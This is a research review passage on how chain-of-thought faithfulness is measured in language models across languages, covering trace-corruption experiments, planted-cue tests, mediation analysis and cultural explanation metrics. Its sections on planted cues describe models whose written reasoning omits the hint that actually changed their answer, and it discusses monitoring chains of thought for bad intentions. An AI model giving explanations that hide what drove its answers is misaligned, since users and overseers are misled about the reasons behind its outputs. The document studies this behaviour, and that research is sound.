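### Cutting and corrupting traces in 11 languages

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the model's answer depends on the reasoning trace in each language by removing the first, middle or last third of the trace, or by changing a number in its last sentence. They recorded how far accuracy fell and how often the model answered with the wrong number they had inserted.

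| Model and language | Fall in accuracy, last third removed (points) | Fall in accuracy, number changed (points) | Answers that copy the wrong number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B, English | 26 | 16 | 12 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, Thai | 22 | 67 | 61 |
| R1-Llama-70B, English | 22 | 41 | 24 |
| R1-Llama-70B, Chinese | 29 | 12 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B, English | 75 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B, Thai | 65 | 20 | 7 |

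R1-Qwen-32B copied the wrong number in 12 percent of its English answers and in 40 to 61 percent of its answers in the ten other languages. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces outside English, and that the copying rate is consistently lower in English. Their figures support this for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of R1-Qwen, but not for every model. R1-Llama-8B copied 52 percent of the wrong numbers in English, more than in six of the other ten languages.

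The Qwen3 models rarely copied the planted number, though removing the last third of the trace sharply reduced their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the problems were in these models' training data. This does not fit well, since a model that had memorised the answers should still answer correctly without the last third. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3 repeats its result several times near the end of the trace, so altering one number leaves the others intact.

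A fall in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of reliance. R1-Qwen-7B solved only 5 percent of the Swahili problems with intact traces, so it could not lose more than 5 points however much it depended on them. Damaging a trace can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets a right answer that becomes wrong. When Zhao and colleagues removed the last third of R1-Qwen-32B's Telugu traces, its accuracy rose by 22 points. Counting every changed answer would avoid both problems.

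The difficulty of the questions also matters. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cut traces at many points and asked for the answer each time. Accuracy on MGSM rose well before the trace had stated the answer, but on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) it typically stayed low until late in the trace. Accuracy also rose earlier in languages with plenty of training text, so a model may seem to ignore the end of its English reasoning only because it has already solved the problem by then. Zhao and colleagues (2026) added 60 AIME problems to their study, but in most languages the models solved too few of them for the results to be informative.

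### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

Zhao and colleagues describe differences between languages without explaining them. Resck and colleagues propose an explanation, the *Reliance Hypothesis*, under which a model relies more on its written reasoning when it can't recall the answer. If so, reliance should rise in languages where models know less, but mainly on questions that depend on knowledge, since a model has to work out an algebra problem in any language.

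They tested this on 1,347 MMMLU questions, each in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Four of the eight subjects depend mostly on knowledge (such as world religions and clinical knowledge) and four mostly on reasoning (such as formal logic and algebra). The four models were Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B.

Their interventions resemble Lanham and colleagues' but differ in some details. Early answering keeps only the first third of the chain. For added mistakes, a larger Qwen model replaces one word with its opposite, and the rest of the chain stays the same. For paraphrasing, the same larger model rewords the first three quarters of the chain, and the tested model writes a new ending. The paraphrases changed the text substantially and altered 16 percent of the answers, compared with 8 percent for added mistakes. Resck and colleagues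 therefore treat paraphrasing as another kind of damage and count a changed answer after a paraphrase as reliance on the chain.

They then estimated how the average score changes with a language's resource level:

average score = level of the model + level of the subject + β × resource level + error

Resource level is the base-10 logarithm of the number of tokens a language has in CulturaX, a collection of web text. It runs from 4.63 for Yoruba to 12.45 for English. A negative β means reliance is higher in languages with less text. The table gives β for Δlog p.

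| Intervention | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Filler tokens | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Added mistakes | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

For added mistakes on knowledge questions, a slope of −0.16 over the 7.82-unit difference in resource level between English and Yoruba predicts an average drop about 1.3 larger in Yoruba. The observed difference was 1.2. With only eight languages, a slope could easily arise by chance, so Resck and colleagues recomputed it for all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight resource levels to the languages and counted how often it was at least as extreme as the observed slope. Three of the four differences between knowledge and reasoning questions were statistically significant.

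The answers themselves show the same pattern. Among questions on knowledge subjects that a model had answered in both English and Yoruba, adding a mistake to the written reasoning changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On reasoning subjects, the counts were 73 and 40. By this count, reliance on the written reasoning was higher in Yoruba than in English for both types of question, but the difference was much larger for knowledge.

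Early answering is an exception. Its slope is not significant on knowledge questions, and on reasoning questions models relied more on the removed two thirds of the chain in languages with more text. A plausible reason is that models solve few of these problems in Yoruba even with the whole chain, so they have fewer correct answers to lose when it is cut.

### How often and how strongly

An average drop can be large because damage affects many answers or because it affects a few answers severely. Resck and colleagues separate the two:

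reliance = rate × magnitude

Reliance is the rate multiplied by the magnitude. The rate is the share of answers whose log-probability falls by more than 0.01, and the magnitude is the average drop among those answers. If an added mistake affected 4 percent of answers with an average drop of 3, reliance would be 0.12. If it affected 35 percent with the same average drop, reliance would be 1.05.

On knowledge questions, added mistakes affected 4 percent of answers in English and 35 percent in Yoruba, while the magnitude of the effect on those answers showed no significant trend. Models in low-resource languages thus relied on their chains for more answers, but not more heavily for each one. On reasoning questions, the share of affected answers also rose in lower-resource languages, but the magnitude shrank, so the average effect stayed flat.

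A drop of 0.01 in log-probability lowers a probability by about 1 percent of its original value, for example from 0.90 to 0.89, so these percentages do not mean that 35 percent of Yoruba answers changed. On world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the share of answers that flipped rose from 2 percent in English to about 10 percent in Yoruba.

The low threshold also makes the rate sensitive to how certain the model was at the start. Suppose a mistake cuts the odds of the original answer to a third. An answer with a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.75, far past the threshold, while one with a probability of 0.9999 falls only to 0.9997 and does not count. In English, 93 percent of answers had a probability above 0.99, against 63 percent in Yoruba, so the same cut in odds would produce a higher rate in Yoruba. Resck and colleagues found that allowing for the model's confidence hardly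 changed the slope of the average drop (−0.16 to −0.14), but that check did not cover the rate. The counts of changed answers are convincing evidence for the direction of the contrast between 4 and 35 percent, but its size is less certain.

Many of the edits were not single-word mistakes either. The Qwen model made exactly one substitution in 67 percent of the English chains but only about half of the Bengali and Swahili ones, and sometimes rewrote or shortened the rest. When Resck and colleagues kept only the single-word edits, the knowledge slope weakened from −0.16 to −0.10.

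### A Simpson's paradox

If models rely on their written reasoning when they can't recall an answer, the answers they are least sure of should depend on it most. Resck and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the averages of the eight languages. On knowledge questions with mistakes added to the reasoning, confidence and reliance had a correlation of −0.97. Within a single language, however, the correlation was −0.01, so a model's less certain Yoruba answers, for example, depended on the reasoning no more than its more certain ones.

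Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern in pooled data vanishes or reverses within each group. In an example with rounded figures from the study, 93 of 100 English answers and 63 of 100 Yoruba answers are confident. A mistake affects 4 percent of the English answers and 35 percent of the Yoruba ones, whether or not the model is confident. When the languages are pooled, it affects about 26 of the 156 confident answers (17 percent) and 13 of the 44 unsure ones (30 percent). Confidence appears to reduce mistakes only because most of the unsure answers are in Yoruba.

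Resck and colleagues argue that a cause at the level of the language should produce this result, and that lack of knowledge is such a cause. The argument is not entirely convincing, because knowledge also varies within a language. A model knows some facts in Yoruba and not others, and on their hypothesis it should rely on its chain more for the facts it lacks. This pattern does not appear, possibly in part because they measured confidence after the model had written its chain. By then the chain has usually made the answer nearly certain, whether or not the model knew it beforehand. A better test would be to ask each question without a chain, then compare how much the model relies on its chain for the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

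Confidence rose with resource level at almost the same rate for both types of question, but reliance changed mainly on knowledge questions, so confidence does not explain the difference between the two types.

### When a model already knows the answer

A model may write a correct explanation of an answer it can also reach without that explanation. Damaging the explanation then has no effect on the answer, and researchers often interpret this low reliance as a sign that the written reasoning is not genuine. In the Lyon case, a model that can produce the French drinking age directly would keep answering 18 after someone corrupted the sentence about the law. The original reasoning was unnecessary, but nothing in it was false. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

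High accuracy also limits how much reliance on written reasoning some tests can detect. On ARC Easy, Lanham and colleagues' model was right 96 percent of the time both with and without a chain of thought. It must have been right both times on at least 92 percent of the questions, so the chain could have changed at most 8 percent of the answers. The model's accuracies on algebra, 28 and 43 percent, set no such limit. Accuracy alone therefore explains some of the difference between the two tests.

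Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, raised a similar objection. They repeated the comparison of model sizes with three families of open models, using the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain as the measure of unfaithfulness. Weak models had high scores for a trivial reason, which was that they preferred certain letters whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options and divided by the share of questions on which the model still chose the same letter:

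normalised unfaithfulness = same answer with and without chain / same letter after shuffling

After this correction, unfaithfulness correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship), whereas before it the two were almost unrelated (R² = 0.025). They warn against using the measure to judge faithfulness, since it would imply that a model's explanations become less faithful just because the model gets better at the task. They suggest that the parameters of capable models contain the information that the chain spells out.

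The correction itself probably creates part of this relationship. A model that always picks A gives the same answer every time and keeps the same letter after shuffling, so it scores 1/1 = 1. On four-option questions, a model that always picks the correct option also gives the same answer every time, but that option keeps its letter after only about a quarter of shuffles, so the model scores 1/0.25 = 4. Neither model relies on its chain, yet the accurate one looks four times as unfaithful. The objection still holds without the correction, because high accuracy limits how often answers can change.

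Differences in accuracy can affect comparisons of faithfulness between languages. In the study by Resck and colleagues, accuracy among usable answers fell from 67 percent in English to 31 percent in Yoruba, so models had less knowledge to rely on when their reasoning chains were damaged. When Resck and colleagues kept only correct answers, the knowledge slope halved to −0.08 and was no longer significant. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank from −0.17 to −0.10 but remained significant.

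This check is weaker than it seems, because a correct answer can be a lucky guess. If the models either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the four options, an accuracy of 31 percent would mean they knew about 8 percent of the answers and guessed another 23 percent correctly. Most of the correct Yoruba answers would then be guesses.

Resck and colleagues treat lack of knowledge as the mechanism behind their result rather than a source of error, and the evidence fits that mechanism reasonably well. Their title claims that faithfulness rises in low-resource languages, but the evidence better supports the claim that answers in those languages depend more on the written reasoning. The models' explanations may be just as honest in English, where the models can more often reach the answer without the written reasoning.

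### When a model copies its last line

High reliance is ambiguous too. If a model works through a problem correctly and then repeats a wrong number from the last sentence, its answer depends on the text but reflects almost none of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to the surface of the trace, but their measure still counts it as stronger faithfulness.

A model that copies its answer from the last line of its reasoning scores differently depending on where the mistake is placed. Zhao and colleagues put the error in the last sentence, so the model appears to rely heavily on its chain. In Resck and colleagues' test, the altered word can be anywhere in the chain and usually leaves the stated conclusion unchanged, so the same model would keep its answer and appear not to rely on its chain. Lanham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting the model rewrite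 everything after the mistake, although this also gives the model a chance to notice and correct the error.

Researchers could separate copying from reasoning by editing each chain in two ways, once changing only an intermediate step and once changing only the conclusion. A model that copies the conclusion would change its answer only after the second edit. Filler tokens are a partial solution because they remove the steps and the conclusion together. Resck and colleagues also got their most robust result with filler tokens, finding a significant difference between knowledge and reasoning questions in 19 of the 21 analyses that used them.

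Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring, in which people or programs read chains of thought to catch errors or bad intentions, may be most informative in low-resource languages. Monitoring benefits when the answer depends on the chain, since monitors can learn little about an answer from a chain that does not affect it. This dependence is not sufficient, because a chain can determine the answer and still omit something that influenced it. Tests with planted cues check for such omissions.

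### Missing answers and small models

A reliance test requires a model to produce a reasoning chain that can be damaged and an answer that can be compared. Resck and colleagues obtained both for 97 percent of the questions in English, but for only 35 percent in Yoruba. The Yoruba share was 69 percent for Qwen, 53 percent for Gemma, 13 percent for Llama and 4 percent for Aya. The Yoruba results therefore describe only the minority of cases in which a model produced both. It is unknown whether the models would have relied on their reasoning in the remaining cases.

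Resck and colleagues gave every model equal weight on each subject to stop Qwen and Gemma from dominating the results. This also gives a very small number of answers great influence. Aya's 4 percent amounts to about 54 Yoruba answers across eight subjects, or roughly seven per subject. They count as much as its English answers, which average about 167 per subject.

| Answers included | Knowledge slope | Difference from reasoning slope |
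|---|---|---|
| All usable answers | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Only groups of at least 30 answers | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Only Gemma and Qwen | −0.06 | −0.06 |

With the sparse groups removed, knowledge answers still depended significantly more on the chain in low-resource languages, but this pattern no longer differed significantly from the one for reasoning questions. Much of the evidence for that difference when mistakes were added to the chain thus comes from Aya, which rarely gave a usable answer in Swahili or Yoruba, and from Llama, which gave usable answers in Swahili but rarely in Yoruba. Swahili and Yoruba also account for most of the range in resource level, so any other way they differ from the remaining six languages could affect the slopes.

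All four models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model that writes long traces. Lanham et al. and Zhao et al. both found that larger models tend to rely less on their written reasoning. If the Reliance Hypothesis is right, a larger model that knows more in Yoruba should depend on its Yoruba chains less often, and the gap with English on knowledge questions should narrow. Researchers could test this on larger open models, since commercial providers often restrict access to the probabilities that these scores require.

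## Faithfulness as disclosure of what influenced the answer

People read a model's explanation partly to decide how far to trust its answer. If the woman in Lyon sees an argument from French law, she will assume that the model and her friend reached 18 independently. If the model only repeated the friend's number, she has only one source but believes she has two. Damaging the chain of thought might not reveal this, because the model may well have followed its legal argument once it had written it. Researchers who define faithfulness as disclosure therefore check whether the explanation mentions what influenced the answer.

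*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) points out that researchers have no true explanation to compare a model's explanation with. The planted-cue test addresses this problem by adding an influence to the prompt, so the researcher knows at least one thing that changed the answer.

### The planted-cue test

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. The cue may be a suggestion from the user, or worked examples in which the answer is always A. If the model switches to the cued answer and its chain of thought doesn't mention the cue, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

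*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates this with the question of whether 3! equals (A) 3 or (B) 6. Without a suggested answer, the model multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 and picks B. When the user suggests A, the model writes that 3! equals 3 and picks A. A reader would attribute the error to bad arithmetic because the reasoning doesn't mention the suggestion.

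The usual score is

disclosure rate = answers that moved to the cue and whose chain mentions it / all answers that moved to the cue

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), working in English as Turpin and colleagues had. They found a disclosure rate of 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models do.

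These rates depend heavily on the method used to decide whether a chain mentions the cue. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* scored the same 10,276 cue-driven answers in three ways. The disclosure rate was 74.4 percent with a keyword search, 82.6 percent with the search combined with language-model judges, and 69.7 percent with a separate judge, Claude Sonnet. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the rates differed by 30.6 points. Sonnet counted a mention only if the argument relied on the cue. Suppose the friend says 21 and the model replies, "Your friend says 21. French law sets the minimum at 21, so the answer is 21." A keyword search would count this as disclosure, but a strict judge might not, because the argument relies on the law. The 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 came from another classifier, so the higher rates of 2026 are not evidence that models have become more open.

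### When the answer does not move

A planted cue can have four outcomes, depending on whether the answer changes and whether the chain mentions the cue. In the table, the woman's friend has told her that the drinking age is 21.

| | Chain mentions the friend | Chain does not mention the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Answer moves from 18 to 21 | Faithful about the cue, but not robust | Unfaithful about the cue, and not robust |
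| Answer stays at 18 | Robust; the model may have considered the remark and rejected it | Robust; no influence on the answer to disclose |

In the bottom row, the model resisted a misleading remark, as it should. But the remark had no visible effect on the answer, so the test cannot show whether the model would have disclosed an influence that did change it. A model that says "Your friend told you 21, so I'll go with 21" is faithful, even though it is not a reliable source on the law.

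Some studies count the bottom row as faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the planted-cue test on 11 open models and reported the share of all answers that passed. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, passed 99 or 100 percent of the time on the three tasks in their main results. On one of these tasks, the next-best model, a Mistral chat model, passed 47 percent of the time. GPT-2's accuracy was close to chance, and it scored so well because the cue hardly ever changed its answer. Its answers also rarely changed when Parcalabescu and Frank cut its chains short, replaced them with dots or added mistakes, but it scored only 0 or 1 percent on those tests because they count an unchanged answer as unfaithful.

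The disclosure rate leaves out answers that the cue didn't move, so it can fall even when fewer answers have a hidden influence. Suppose a cue moves 40 of a model's 100 answers and the chain of thought discloses it in 20 of them. After further training, the cue moves only 10 answers and the chain of thought discloses it in 2. The disclosure rate falls from 50 to 20 percent, but the number of answers with a hidden influence also falls, from 20 to 8. Researchers need to report both how often the cue moves the answer and how often the chain of thought discloses it.

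Parcalabescu and Frank also object that a model may not recognise the cue. It can learn from a set of examples to choose A without representing that habit as something it could report. The model would then not be concealing anything, but the reader still would not learn from its explanation what produced the answer.

### A chain that drives the answer and omits the cue

In the example with 3!, suppose the researcher leaves the user's suggestion in the prompt but replaces the reasoning with dots, and the model goes back to 6. The wrong answer then depended on the false step, "3! equals 3", so the reasoning counts as faithful on the reliance view. It does not count as faithful on the disclosure view, because the model wrote that step in response to a suggestion it never mentioned.

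In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with one of three cues: a claim that a Stanford professor favoured an option, metadata that revealed the option, or black squares that marked it. The cue always pointed to an option the model had not chosen. When the model switched to that option, the cue was missing from its chain of thought at least 80 percent of the time, and almost always when the cue was metadata or black squares.

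They then replaced these silent chains with dots. In many settings more than 20 percent of the answers changed, and 60 percent changed for one Llama model with black squares. They also trained models to forget a single reasoning step, then asked the question again without a chain. For the same Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

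They conclude that the planted-cue test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parameters, and a short text has to leave most of it out. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects a chain of thought to list every influence. But the test only counts answers that switched to the cued option, so the omitted cue is usually the reason the model gave that answer, which is what the reader most needs to know.

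To support the claim of incompleteness, Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 responses to each question and measured how likely it was that at least one of *k* chains would mention the cue. If *n* responses moved to the cued answer and *c* of their chains mention the cue,

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If four of 32 chains mention the cue, faithful@1 is 0.125 and faithful@16 is 0.95. With the professor's suggestion, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, the curves hardly rose.

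Zaman and Srivastava argue that if models mentioned the cue only at random, the curves would rise in a similar way for every type of cue. But the curves would still differ if models mentioned some cues more often than others. If a model mentions the professor at random in 13 percent of its chains, faithful@16 will be about 0.89. If it mentions the metadata in 0.2 percent, faithful@16 will be about 0.03, and the curve will look flat. The measure shows that models sometimes disclose the cue, but a user normally reads only one chain, so the relevant figure for them is faithful@1.

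Their causal evidence is stronger. *Causal mediation analysis* separates the part of the cue's effect that acts directly on the answer from the part that passes through the chain. Let *p* be the probability of the cued answer, averaged over questions:

direct effect = p(cue in prompt, original chain) − p(no cue, original chain)

indirect effect = p(no cue, chain written with the cue) − p(no cue, original chain)

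Suppose *p* is 0.10 with neither the cue nor the chain the model writes when it sees the cue. Adding only the cue raises *p* to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Adding only that chain raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40, so the cue works mostly through the chain.

The indirect effect of the professor's suggestion was significantly above zero for every small model and task, even though the chains did not mention the professor. Direct effects were generally larger with metadata and indirect effects with black squares. These results show that such chains can influence the answer and are not always written after the fact. They provide less evidence about whether the steps matter, because a model that only copied the chain's conclusion would also show a large indirect effect.

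Larger models disclosed the cue somewhat more often. Zaman and Srivastava tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and the share of chains that did not mention the cue fell as low as 65 percent on one set of questions. For Qwen3 with the metadata cue, the indirect effect was negative, so the chain it wrote when given the cue made the cued answer less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava describe the planted-cue test as a useful measure of reporting and recommend combining it with mediation analysis and tests that damage the chain. That seems right, but the results should be reported separately. When the indirect effect is large and the disclosure rate is low, the chain carries an influence its reader cannot see. Someone who monitors chains for hidden influences would want to find these cases, and averaging the two scores would obscure them.

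### Checking the measures against known reasons

Comparing the tests with one another can't show which is right. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava therefore created cases in which they knew the reason for an answer, using two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. One version was given the information that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. For the first version, a good measure should score this explanation higher than "No, she is a lawyer."

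*Diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs in which the measure gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Scoring explanations at random would give 0.5. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three of the four tasks. CC-SHAP, in the last row, compares the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

| Measure | Facts: Qwen, Gemma | Counting objects: Qwen, Gemma | Multi-step questions: Qwen, Gemma |
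|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Added mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

No measure was significantly better than chance for both models on every task. Paraphrasing was the most dependable, but it still picked the wrong explanation in about four of ten pairs. The filler-token measure did very well on facts for Qwen but much worse than chance for Gemma, so validating it on one model could badly mislead a researcher about the other.

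The fourth task, analogies, is missing from the table because the edits for it often failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the explanation it was edited to favor than to the other one. On analogies, this happened less than half the time.

The comparison did not include the planted-cue test, but it did include a similar one that inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. This test scored 0.000 for both models on all four tasks. It gives only a pass or a fail, and Zaman and Srivastava's formula counts a tie as a failure, so a pair scores zero even when both explanations pass. This result therefore shows that the test rarely distinguishes two explanations of the same answer, not that it scores the unfaithful one higher. Ties probably also explain much of why continuous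 scores did better than pass-or-fail versions of the same measures.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) used disclosure as the standard to test other measures of faithfulness. It compared two models that differ in how readily they put influences into words. Measures based on entropy and on gradients ranked the models in the expected order, but a measure that masks part of the model's attention to test whether the reasoning chain is necessary ranked them the other way round. Measures of disclosure and reliance can therefore disagree about which model is more faithful.

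### Comparing what influenced the answer and the explanation

Planted cues reveal only the influences a researcher thinks to plant. Parcalabescu and Frank designed CC-SHAP to work on ordinary prompts. It uses *Shapley values* to measure how much each prompt token contributes to an output. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output's probability when that token is added to different subsets of the other tokens.

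They compute these values for the answer and for every token of the explanation, then average over the explanation. They divide each token's value by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives two lists of shares, *a* for the answer and *e* for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ eⱼ²)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the Lyon prompt has three parts: the question about drinking, the word "France" and the friend's remark. Their shares in the answer are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and their shares in the explanation are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The score is 0.44, because the friend's remark largely determined the answer but hardly affected the explanation.

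If the remark had a share of 0.7 in both, the score could reach 1 even if the explanation covered only French law. As in the example with 3!, the remark would have shaped the legal argument without appearing in it. CC-SHAP can therefore detect when an explanation depends on different parts of the prompt than the answer does, but not whether the explanation discloses what it depends on.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that their measure, CC-SHAP, and all the earlier tests capture *self-consistency*, which is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it, because the processes behind the answer and the explanation could differ even when their outputs fit together. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, CC-SHAP for chains of thought ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, and was higher for the chat version of Mistral than for the version without chat training. They present the measure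 as an improvement for weak models such as GPT-2, which scored 0.00 on this task. But on a common-sense task, GPT-2 had the highest score of all 11 models, 0.35, with an accuracy of 49 percent where guessing would give 50. The method is also slow, at about four minutes per example.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds a causal step to this kind of comparison. It identifies concepts that are active inside a model both when it answers directly and when it writes a chain of thought, removes those concepts from the computation, and measures how much the answer's probability falls. A small fall means the shared concepts did little to produce the answer, even if the two sets of concepts match closely.

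### Why a judge sees plausibility

The easiest way to evaluate explanations is to have a person or another model read and rate them. These ratings measure *plausibility*, or how convincing an explanation is to a reader, because an explanation can read the same whether or not the reasoning it gives produced the answer. In the Lyon case, "I said 18 because your friend did" would be faithful but get a poor rating, while the argument from French law would get a good one.

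An explanation that sounds wrong is equally hard to interpret because, as Parcalabescu and Frank note, following earlier work, the model may have accurately reported bad reasoning or misreported good reasoning. A judge can reliably check whether a chain of thought mentions a known cue only because the researcher has already shown that the cue changed the answer.

Even detecting whether a chain mentions the cue is difficult. The judge in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments agreed with the researchers' labels 80 percent of the time, but it found only 31 percent of the chains that mentioned the cue, and only 36 percent of the chains it flagged actually mentioned it. If these figures describe the same sample, about 16 percent of the chains mentioned the cue, and a judge that always answered "not mentioned" would have agreed with the labels 84 percent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated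 two of their analyses on chains that contained no words from the cue, and their conclusions held.

*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) shows that plausibility and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. Models classified non-English text and cited the words that supported their decision, explaining themselves either in the language of the text or in English. For Qwen 2.5 7B on Bengali text, switching the explanation to English raised the overlap between the cited words and those chosen by people from 0.375 to 0.507. On Hindi text, the effect of deleting the cited words from the input fell from 0.719 to 0.461, so the model had depended on them less. Accuracy hardly changed. A reviewer who saw only the explanations would probably have preferred the English ones.

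*ICE* (2026) found no relationship in English between how well the highlighted words matched people's choices and how faithful they were. For three models, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04.

*Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?* (2025) had models identify the emotion in Persian texts and name the words that influenced them, either before or after giving the answer. It compared these words with the ones that human annotators picked, and describes this as evaluating faithfulness. But a model could agree with the annotators and still misreport its own reason, for example by naming the word "furious" when it had recognised anger from an exclamation mark.

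### Scoring explanations of cultural answers

Hossain and Afli (2025), in *CRaFT*, replace the judge with formulas. They put 50 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-4o, DeepSeek and FANAR, an Arabic-focused model, and asked for an answer and an explanation. The system prompt told the model that it was, for example, an Arabic chatbot. Each question came in English and in Arabic, Bengali or Spanish, three times each, which produced 2,100 pairs of answers and explanations. (FANAR took part only in Arabic.)

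A program turned each explanation into a numerical representation of its meaning, an embedding, and computed four measures:

- *Cultural fluency* is 0.7 times the explanation's similarity to a list of 33 phrases such as "family unity" and "religious observance", plus 0.3 times a depth score based on its length, its sentences and words such as "because".
- *Deviation* is 1 minus the similarity between the explanation and the question.
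- *Consistency* is how often the answer stays the same over three runs and, separately, how similar the explanations are.
- *Linguistic adaptation* is 1 minus the similarity between the English explanation and the one in the other language.

For GPT-4o, cultural fluency fell from 0.330 to 0.282 when the question was in Arabic instead of English, rose from 0.318 to 0.503 in Bengali, and changed little in Spanish. Hossain and Afli conclude that models reason differently depending on the language. But any 50-word explanation that uses "because" three times scores at least 0.24 for depth alone, regardless of its content. The phrase list also gives higher scores to conventional views, so an Arabic speaker's secular argument would probably score below a religious one.

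The linguistic adaptation score has no baseline for run-to-run variation. FANAR scored 0.325, but its explanations of the same question in the same language already differed by 0.315 between runs, so changing the language added almost nothing. For GPT-4o in Arabic, the score was 0.492 and the difference between runs was 0.387. Most of the measured adaptation would have appeared without any change of language.

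None of the four measures compares an explanation with the answer it is meant to explain. In one of Hossain and Afli's examples, GPT-4o agrees that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, then explains that Arab culture does not recognise such families and that children should grow up with a man and a woman. The explanation contradicts the answer, but its references to religion and family would raise its cultural fluency score. Hossain and Afli leave checking the measures against human ratings to future work. Human raters would probably notice this contradiction, but they could not tell what led GPT-4o to agree.

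## Whether scores from different languages can be compared

When a model scores differently in two languages, the difference may come from the test rather than the model. Its answers may look less like Egyptians' answers in Arabic because someone translated a survey question badly. Its reliance on written reasoning may look higher in Yoruba because only a third of its Yoruba replies were usable. Its explanations may get better ratings in Hindi because the judge is more lenient in Hindi.

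In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, a test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer, whatever group they belong to. Suppose a survey measures how religious people are by asking how often they attend services. The Catholic Church expects its members at Mass every Sunday, whereas Islamic law generally requires only men to attend Friday prayers. A devout woman in Cairo who prays at home may therefore score lower than an equally devout woman in Warsaw, even if the question is translated perfectly.

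With language models, the "groups" are often the same model in two languages, and nobody knows beforehand whether it is equally capable in both. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, shows why this matters. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). With an ability of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the model has a 73 percent chance of being right. Suppose this falls to 50 percent in Swahili. Either the model's ability has dropped to 0 or translation has raised the difficulty to 1, and the formula gives the same result for both. If every question shifts by the same amount, no number of questions will separate the two explanations. Researchers need evidence from outside the scores.

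### Translated questions

Many multilingual tests are translations of MMLU, whose exam questions were written in English. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators read 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and mark whether answering required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. By majority vote, 792 of the 2,850 questions (28 percent) required such knowledge. The share was 68 percent in the humanities but only 2 to 3 percent in science and technology. The share across all of MMLU may differ from 28 percent because the sample gave every subject equal weight. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe.

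These questions are still about American subjects after translation. A question about US history has the same answer in Swahili, so it can test whether a model's knowledge carries over from English, but it is a poor measure of how well the model serves Swahili speakers.

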